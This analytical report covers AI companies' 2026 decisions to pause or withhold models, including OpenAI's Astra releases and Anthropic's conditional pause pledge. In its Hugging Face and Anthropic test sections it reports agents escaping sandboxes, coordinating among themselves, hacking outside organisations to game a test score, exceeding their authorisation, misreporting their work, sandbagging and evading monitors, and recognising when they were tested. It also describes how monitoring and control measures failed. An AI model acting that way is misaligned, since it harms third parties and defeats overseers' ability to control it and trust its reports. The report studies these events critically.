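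The government has a better claim than Anthropic to decide what risks the public should bear, because voters can remove a government. It can also act quickly. Officials halted Fable 5 three days after its release, whereas the British and European investigations of Grok were still open many months after they began.

Voters can't judge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that by the evening of 12 June officials had described the evidence only verbally. It also points out that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies action. Much of what the public knows about the order comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the order look unjustified. Even so, the company had published far more about its decision to withhold Mythos than the government had told it about the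 order to restrict Fable 5.

The lack of reasons matters more because the government was already in dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic had reason to settle quickly because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. None of this proves that the order was a pretext. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell a safety decision from a political one, and other developers don't know what might get their next model recalled. The order made Anthropic accountable to officials, which is weaker than accountability to the public.

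Officials do have a good reason to keep some evidence secret, since publishing a working jailbreak would help criminals use it. Software researchers already handle this problem by reporting a flaw privately, then publishing it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. A government could similarly announce in advance who may halt a model and on what kind of evidence, keep the jailbreak secret while the developer repairs the safeguards, and publish its reasons afterwards. Anthropic says it would accept a government power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute. Some proposed licensing and testing laws would try to create such a system.

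## GPT-6 Astra released and GPT-6.1 Astra held back

The dispute over Fable 5 was about what the public might do with it, but in July 2026 a model that OpenAI had never meant to release broke into another company's computers without any user's involvement. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the highest level of cyber risk in the company's policy. On 28 September, it dropped the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model went beyond its instructions and did not report its work accurately enough.

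### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks to test how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The testers had turned off some of the safeguards that customers get, to see the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet.

The agents found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), they also got into four other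 services, which OpenAI did not name.

Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they were trying to cheat on the test. The test included 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Most of the agents already had the right answer by then, but they kept going because they had read that the scoring program would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

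Some agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside the task, then carried on. One stopped to wait for approval, and another agent gave it, with a six-minute deadline.

As with the earlier incidents inside Anthropic, a rule about public release would not have helped. OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public models and concluded that they would have stopped the attack. If so, Hugging Face was less protected from the unreleased model than from the public ones. Testers need to switch off refusals to find out whether a model can hack, but they can still monitor it during the test. At the time, OpenAI was not monitoring every test in which a model used tools.

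### The warnings OpenAI missed

The agents started leaving one another messages on 12 May, and one of them reached the internet on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed both behaviours in late May. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. The managers who dealt with the outage did not know about the agents' message board, but their repairs erased it. They restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had built a new message board.

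Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs before the breach. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* adds that OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment (making models behave as intended) as much as of security.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. OpenAI learned that it was responsible the next day, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. Hugging Face had known about the attack for at least four days before OpenAI learned that its own agents had carried it out.

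Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their 91 pages are therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved during the attack, but they do not cover the warnings in May or the week after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own network. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's 37-page report for those events, though it does include facts that embarrass the company, such as that a team saw the problem in May.

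Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had also broken into outside organisations during tests.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI stopped or slowed several kinds of work in 2026.

| What OpenAI paused | When it resumed |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned training run of that kind | 28 August |
| Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, from 7 August | In stages, as each project met them |
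| Training and internal use of its most capable models, from 20 September | 1 October |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new controls. They include automatic monitoring of every test and reinforcement-learning run in which a model uses tools, if that model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model that summer. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to stop, which puts the burden of proof where Stuart Russell wanted it.

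OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The company also wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a total. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, Business Today reported.

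### What the Critical level requires

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023, sets capability thresholds for several dangers, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research. The two main levels are High and Critical. In hacking, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help.
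- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The framework still allows OpenAI to release such a model once it believes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. "Sufficiently" leaves as much room for judgement as "unreasonable" does in Russell's rule, and under the framework OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

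OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI tightened its controls without waiting for proof, which it had by 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

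Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated Critical, so the model behind the attack on Hugging Face did not have that label. Its agents still broke into the company, partly by sharing what they found. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, warns in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that testing agents one at a time cannot always predict what a group will do. A threshold based on what one copy of a model can do may therefore be too high for a thousand copies.

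### The safeguards on Astra

To guard against criminals who might use Astra, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably, added classifiers, and set stricter limits on accounts it considered risky. It also restricted the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers, with a programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, to follow. To guard against Astra taking harmful actions on its own, OpenAI trained it to stay within its instructions and added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

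Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards may interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that another company's software sends through the API stops.

Restricting a model's functions is a weaker constraint than restricting access to the model. Anthropic gave only its partners access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI first offered Astra to a limited set of organisations, then within days to all paying ChatGPT subscribers. Ordinary subscribers therefore use a model that has the dangerous abilities, and they rely on the same safeguards as everyone else to stop criminals from using those abilities.

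Those safeguards had improved. In OpenAI's tests with known jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. The real chance of getting help is probably lower, because a model that resists one jailbreak tends to resist similar ones, and an attacker who gets past the refusals still has to get past the classifiers.

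### Two tests that disagree

OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model. Its main evidence was a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which it gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. Britain's AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In a simulation, it checked whether the model would attack a target outside its task by tampering with software that other people rely on, which is known as a supply-chain attack.

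| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted to attack the surrounding systems (OpenAI) | 56% | 0% |
| Completed an attack on a target outside its task (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

AISI's figures come from The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives GPT-5.6 Sol 48% rather than 56% in what seems to be a similar test. Both sources give Astra zero.

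Hacking skill can explain part of the disagreement, because AISI counted completed attacks and a better hacker completes more of the attacks it attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol may have tried just as often and failed. But skill does not explain the zero in OpenAI's test. A model that completed such an attack in 29.2% of AISI's runs must have attempted one at least that often, so its good behaviour in OpenAI's test did not carry over to AISI's.

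Astra may also have recognised when it was being tested in some cases. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of this in 41.1% of samples when the model was reasoning at length. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The critical essay *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that some of what OpenAI presents as good news about Astra's alignment may be a warning sign.

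The monitor, which is supposed to catch whatever training misses, has also become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught and sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI points out that the model was following instructions in these tests, and Forkast notes that monitors looking only at actions work better on Astra than on its predecessor. Still, OpenAI had reason to doubt both layers of protection it was relying on against harmful actions by the model itself.

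None of this proves that the release was a mistake. AISI tested Astra with the classifiers switched off, but customers get it with them on. AISI's result shows how much depends on the classifiers. OpenAI could have waited until it was able to explain why the two tests disagreed, though each month of waiting would also have kept a better tool from people who repair software.

### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

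The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation or for how it described its work to users.

OpenAI did not define these measures publicly, according to Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, one of the scientists quoted by the Science Media Centre. He took the first to mean that a model may pursue its goal only within the limits set for it. For example, a user might ask an agent to update sales figures in a file that turns out to be locked. If the agent opens the file with a colleague's password, it has exceeded its authorisation. If it then reports only that it updated the figures, the breach becomes much more dangerous, because the user won't know that anything needs putting right.

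Jain described a trade-off with what the company calls laziness, or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. In July, OpenAI had described the same problem with another model, which often kept trying when it hit a restriction, sometimes by looking for a way out of its sandbox. OpenAI's older models had stopped and gone back to the user.

Suppose an agent runs into an obstacle in each of 100 tasks. A lazy model gives up on all of them, while a persistent one finishes 80 but does something the user never allowed in five of those. If a properly finished task is worth £20, the other 75 are worth £1,500, so persistence produces a net gain only if the five oversteps cost less than £300 each on average. Opening a locked spreadsheet might cost less than that, but deleting a customer database would cost far more.

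A developer can try to avoid the trade-off by training a model to persist in permitted ways and to ask before trying anything else. OpenAI believes it partly managed this with GPT-6 Astra, which still solved some of the hard hacking tasks without cheating. But it is often unclear what a user has permitted. Someone who asks an agent to "sort out my inbox" may or may not want it to delete anything.

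Baronchelli found it strange that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He is right that a known fault is a good reason to wait. The comparison is less helpful for deciding how long to wait. OpenAI had identified the hazard and compared the alternatives, but, as Baronchelli also notes, the published information doesn't show how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm.

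### Delayed or cancelled?

Reports at the time disagreed. Beaumont's Associated Press article, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay, while AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not release the model at all.

AFP was right. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as scrapped. For customers this was closer to a delay, because they had expected a better Astra in October and got one 17 to 47 days later, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release it.

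The replacement is more dangerous by OpenAI's own measures. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates it Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry. It is also OpenAI's first publicly released model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters.

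Presumably OpenAI thought that GPT-6.2 Astra passed the two measures its predecessor had failed. Barez warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily solve the problem. The conflicting results from the two tests of GPT-6 Astra lend that warning some support. To know whether the problem was solved, the public would need results from tests that OpenAI had not used in training, preferably run by someone outside the company.

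### Why release one and not the other?

There is a technical argument for releasing GPT-6 Astra, which can break into well-protected systems, while holding back GPT-6.1 Astra for overstepping its instructions. A classifier can recognise many requests for help with hacking, and a company can reserve the riskiest functions for people it has checked. It is much harder to build a filter that can determine what each user has authorised, or whether a report of finished work is true. Overstepping and false reporting therefore have to be fixed mostly in the model itself.

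OpenAI also had good business reasons not to sell GPT-6.1 Astra, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work lets down the paying customer. A company in Qi's model likewise delays release because a better product earns more. If criminals misuse Astra, however, most of the damage falls on people who never bought it. Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore fairly weak evidence of how much OpenAI would give up to protect strangers.

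The training pauses are better evidence. They were mainly meant to stop agents from getting into other people's systems, and they did not directly benefit customers. OpenAI also had selfish reasons for them, since the agents had also taken over part of its own network, and another break-in would have brought lawsuits and more scrutiny from regulators.

### The September pause

The summer's security work did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and, according to Beaumont, promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It had also disclosed cases in which agents exceeded their instructions, including by visiting US government websites.

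OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. This was about a month after OpenAI had restarted its largest training run under controls it considered strong enough.

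OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October. It reported that its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a modest assurance, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not limited to trivial methods. But testing its own defences this way was sensible, and it also uncovered a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, whose maintainers then released a fix.

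An 11-day pause was long enough to find and fix specific weaknesses, but probably too short to change how the models behave when they meet an obstacle.

### What restraint cost OpenAI

Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that before OpenAI released GPT-6.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on Artificial Analysis's general index at a lower price.

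| Model | Score on the index, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 57 |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored, so the table cannot show how much of the gap came from withholding it. OpenAI also had another model to sell, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released on 29 September, the day after it withheld the larger model. *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Sol's performance was similar to Astra's and its price much lower.

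Investors do not appear to have been deterred. In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though it had postponed its stock market listing until 2027. The pauses and the cancelled release evidently didn't ruin the company, but they weakened its position, which helps explain why Altman wants shared safety standards that would bind its competitors too.

### Who could check?

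OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity found many more incidents than the summer's break-ins. By 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The incidents varied in seriousness, and in those involving the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, the agents had read information that was already public. Most organisations cannot tell that a visitor is an AI agent from a particular company, so they depend on OpenAI to search its records, recognise an incident and tell them promptly.

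OpenAI also writes the policy that it applies. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August. A revision was overdue, since the old version had not led OpenAI to properly monitor the model that attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI could also use its control of the policy to relax a threshold that was delaying a profitable model.

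Barez welcomed the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for enforceable rules written by governments.

OpenAI has allowed some outside review. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October.

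## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to its stock market listing

OpenAI paused work in 2026 after its agents had broken into other people's computers. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to stop before any such harm occurred. It adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for adding safeguards as its models become more capable, and pledged never to train a model without adequate safety measures already in place. In February 2026 it replaced that pledge with one that depends on its lead over its rivals. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, it announced that it had delayed training its next model anyway.

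### How rivals entered the promise

According to The Next Web, Anthropic pledged in 2023 not to train a model if the company's own safeguards weren't good enough. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the third version of the policy, from February 2026, in which Anthropic now says it will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

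| Anthropic's position, if its safeguards are inadequate | 2023 pledge | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Well ahead of every rival | Must delay | Must delay |
| Slightly ahead, or level | Must delay | May continue |
| Behind | Must delay | May continue |

Anthropic has always decided for itself whether its safeguards are adequate, and it now also decides whether it has a significant lead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, the new version of the promise will almost never require a delay.

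TBPN Digest (2026) summarised the change differently, saying that Anthropic may release a model it considers dangerous if competitors have already released comparably risky ones. That would be an argument about marginal risk, with the same weakness as the argument for open weights, since each release raises the baseline for the next. The wording that Axios quotes is looser still, because it depends on Anthropic's lead, which a rival can end by catching up in private without releasing anything.

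### The case for a conditional promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", The Next Web reports. A spokeswoman added that governments had come to care more about competitiveness, while discussions of safety had made no progress at the federal level. Both reasons reflect the worry that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one will take the lead.

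Roger Dearnaley put rough numbers on this worry in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong forum post. If things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if anyone else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet, even for someone who finds a 20% chance of disaster appalling.

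The argument works only if Anthropic really is safer than its rivals, and every company can believe that about itself. It also compares racing with giving up for good, whereas Anthropic had promised a delay. Suppose a pause to improve safeguards would raise Anthropic's chance of a good outcome from 80% to 85%, but might let a rival get there first. Pausing is better if the chance of losing the race because of it is below 20%. A company with a lead of several months could easily stay below that with a six-week pause, but probably not with a two-year one.

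Events that same month gave Anthropic's argument some support. The Pentagon cut its use of Claude in a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks. But Axios also notes that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days, so Anthropic's refusal didn't drive away every kind of customer.

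The new wording fits poorly with Amodei's own theory of how Anthropic does good. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it a "Race to the Top". In this theory, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits choose the company because of it, and rivals copy the practice to avoid losing recruits. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why. If this works as well as he believes, a pause by Anthropic alone should put pressure on its rivals to pause too, whereas the February wording assumes that they will overtake it.

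### Could the promise ever bind?

If every leading company adopted the February wording, only one at a time could have to delay, because only one could have a significant lead. In a close race, none would have to. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team has the most reason to cut corners on safety when it knows a rival is just behind.

The blogger at Tech Trenches made a similar complaint in June 2026 about an Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. He argued that at least one rival would never slow down, so Anthropic would never have to either. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies had stalled regulation for years, and that the race between them might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

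In Anthropic's defence, an unconditional pledge is of little use if the company will abandon it under pressure, and announcing the exception beforehand is more honest. Anthropic has also shown more restraint than its policy required, most clearly when it withheld Mythos over a danger the policy didn't cover. But the public must then rely on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders, which a written promise was supposed to make unnecessary.

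### Break-ins during tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In October, in the prospectus it published before selling shares, the company disclosed further failures.

NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, citing the prospectus, reports that four models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. The models weren't supposed to have web access, but an error in tests with an outside partner left them connected. One of them, an early version, was working on an unsolvable task. It found a stored password, gained administrator access to a third party's system, obtained more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal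 data.

OpenAI's agents had got onto the internet on their own, whereas Anthropic's were connected by mistake. A wrong setting is easier to fix, but it doesn't explain why a model given an impossible exercise broke into a stranger's system. Sessions of ten hours or more also suggest that nobody was watching closely enough to stop it. Anthropic says it found no evidence that its models tried to evade human oversight or worked together, as OpenAI's had.

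Anthropic responded by suspending some of its cybersecurity tests and pausing the riskier environments it uses for reinforcement learning. These measures delayed the training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The pauses were partial, and Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. A company that stops testing its models' hacking skills also learns less about how dangerous the models are.

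### Four measures in November

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes a federal law and lists the measures Anthropic has taken voluntarily in the meantime, four of which involve waiting.

| Measure | What has to wait | What can continue | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The first stage of training for the next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, from November to January |
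| Hold on general release | Public launch of some new frontier models | Sales of existing models | Until Anthropic's misuse classifiers are good enough |
| Limit on one internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model by staff | Limited use and testing | While Anthropic strengthened its monitoring and controls |
| 14-day rule | Use of each model that "advances the frontier" to make later models more capable | Work on alignment, safety and security | Two weeks after training each such model |

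Several news reports confused the hold on release with the six-week delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats them as one measure, and the headline of HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) gives January as the new Claude's release date. January is when Anthropic plans to start training it. Training can take weeks or months, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) points out, and testing adds more time. Scripps News distinguished the hold from the delay.

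Holding back a release and delaying pretraining protect against different things. Holding back a release, as with Mythos, keeps a model from criminals, but the staff who build the next model still have access to it. Delaying pretraining is mainly meant to make the next model harder to steal and better behaved, and does nothing to stop criminals from misusing today's models.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using the delay to move staff and improve security. It has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, and it has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its systems. If the reassignments last, they may matter more than the delay, because they also slow the work that continues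 during it. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

### How much do the measures slow development?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week pretraining delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland works on the AI Futures Project, the group behind the post that criticised Anthropic for withholding Mythos. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect, but the basic reasoning is sound, because research continues during the delay and the training run that starts in January can use six more weeks of improvements.

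He expects the 14-day rule to have a larger effect. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, so the comparison between the two measures is more useful than the exact figures.

A two-week wait for each new model sets research back by less than two weeks, because researchers can keep using the current model. Suppose, for example, that they work at twice their unaided speed with the current model and would work at 2.5 times that speed with the new one. They would lose a fifth of what they could have done in those 14 days, or 2.8 days of work. With six such models in a year, the company would lose about 17 days. The rule therefore has the most effect when each new model is much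 better at research than the last, which is also when a delay is most useful.

The rule has two gaps, because Anthropic decides both which models advance the frontier and what counts as safety work. The second is hard to decide even in good faith. A tool that finds errors in training data, for instance, could make the next model both safer and more capable.

### What the prospectus said about delay

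In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. The disclosure was among the risk factors, where companies warn investors what could go wrong. Anthropic also warned there that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained competitors. In November Amodei presented what appears to be the same delay as evidence of a higher standard of safety, and gave better alignment as an additional reason for it.

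The warning to investors was reasonable. More than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so Anthropic has to keep replacing its products. It has also committed at least $417bn to renting chips and servers, and must pay most of that even if its models sell poorly. Growth had also slowed, from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third.

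Nobody has published an estimate of what the delay will cost, but a rough one is possible. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8bn, or about $1.3bn a week. If the next model would raise revenue by 10% and the delay postpones its launch by the full six weeks, Anthropic would lose nearly $800m in sales. That is a lot of money to give up for safety, though it is about 1% of what the company raised from its listing. The 10% is a guess, and the loss would be much larger if customers switched to a rival and stayed.

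thezvi also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators. The November measures went somewhat further than that. Nothing in the February wording obviously forced Anthropic to take them, since rivals were close behind.

### The listing and the share price

On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so the hold on general release presumably applies to later models. The company's shares began trading on 19 November, in a sale that raised $81bn, the largest ever. Anthropic was worth $2 trillion at one point that day and about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. Tech Trenches observes that everything Anthropic needed to sell that quarter arrived on time, and that no customer was yet waiting for the training run it delayed.

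On 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Tech Trenches reports that MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever Amodei wrote, so the rise is not clear evidence that investors reward restraint.

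The timing fits index-fund buying as an explanation for part of the rise. HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, reported the shares up 8% at $99 during the day, so about half the gain came later, when index funds would have been buying. Traders who knew the funds would buy could also have bought earlier in the day. The pretraining delay had been public for five weeks, so the share price should already have reflected its cost. The rise shows little more than that the essay didn't frighten investors.

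Shareholders would have had trouble stopping the delay even if they had disliked it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can appoint and remove most of the directors, although thezvi says that the founders and employees together can overrule it. This arrangement protects a cautious decision from impatient investors, but it would protect a reckless decision by the founders nearly as well.

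### Who can check the delay?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and outsiders may not see training begin in January. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. That is possible, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company completed a training run for one unreleased model in September or October.

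There are still reasons to believe the delay is real. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, as even Tech Trenches concedes. Another commenter thought an employee would expose a fake pause, and more than 100 people are changing jobs because of the pause, so many employees would be in a position to know. Neither reason helps outsiders judge whether six weeks is long enough, or whether the security work has succeeded when Anthropic declares it finished.

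Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with something like an employee's access, could help with that. Amodei committed Anthropic to using them in September, and OpenAI followed, which supports his Race to the Top. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture among the first at Anthropic. However, thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. He also quotes Amodei's view that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

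Evaluators with enough access could compare the original training schedule with the new one and use computer records to check whether staff used a new model for forbidden research during its first 14 days. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research. Tech Trenches found no mention in the essay of anyone checking the 14 days or of plans to publish a record of them.

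### What METR found inside Anthropic

A separate study, which Anthropic and METR began planning before the evaluators' programme, suggests what outsiders can learn. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

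METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, which had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, mostly by assisting human researchers.

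If METR is right, the November delay looks small. At double speed, Anthropic would make as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. Even if it stopped all research for six weeks of that time, which it isn't doing, it would still make about nine months' worth of progress at the old pace.

The study also shows how much a company can withhold from the public after giving outsiders access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers can't check most of the reasoning. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts this drawback. He says the details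 were commercially sensitive and would have shown rivals how to go faster, which would make the danger worse.

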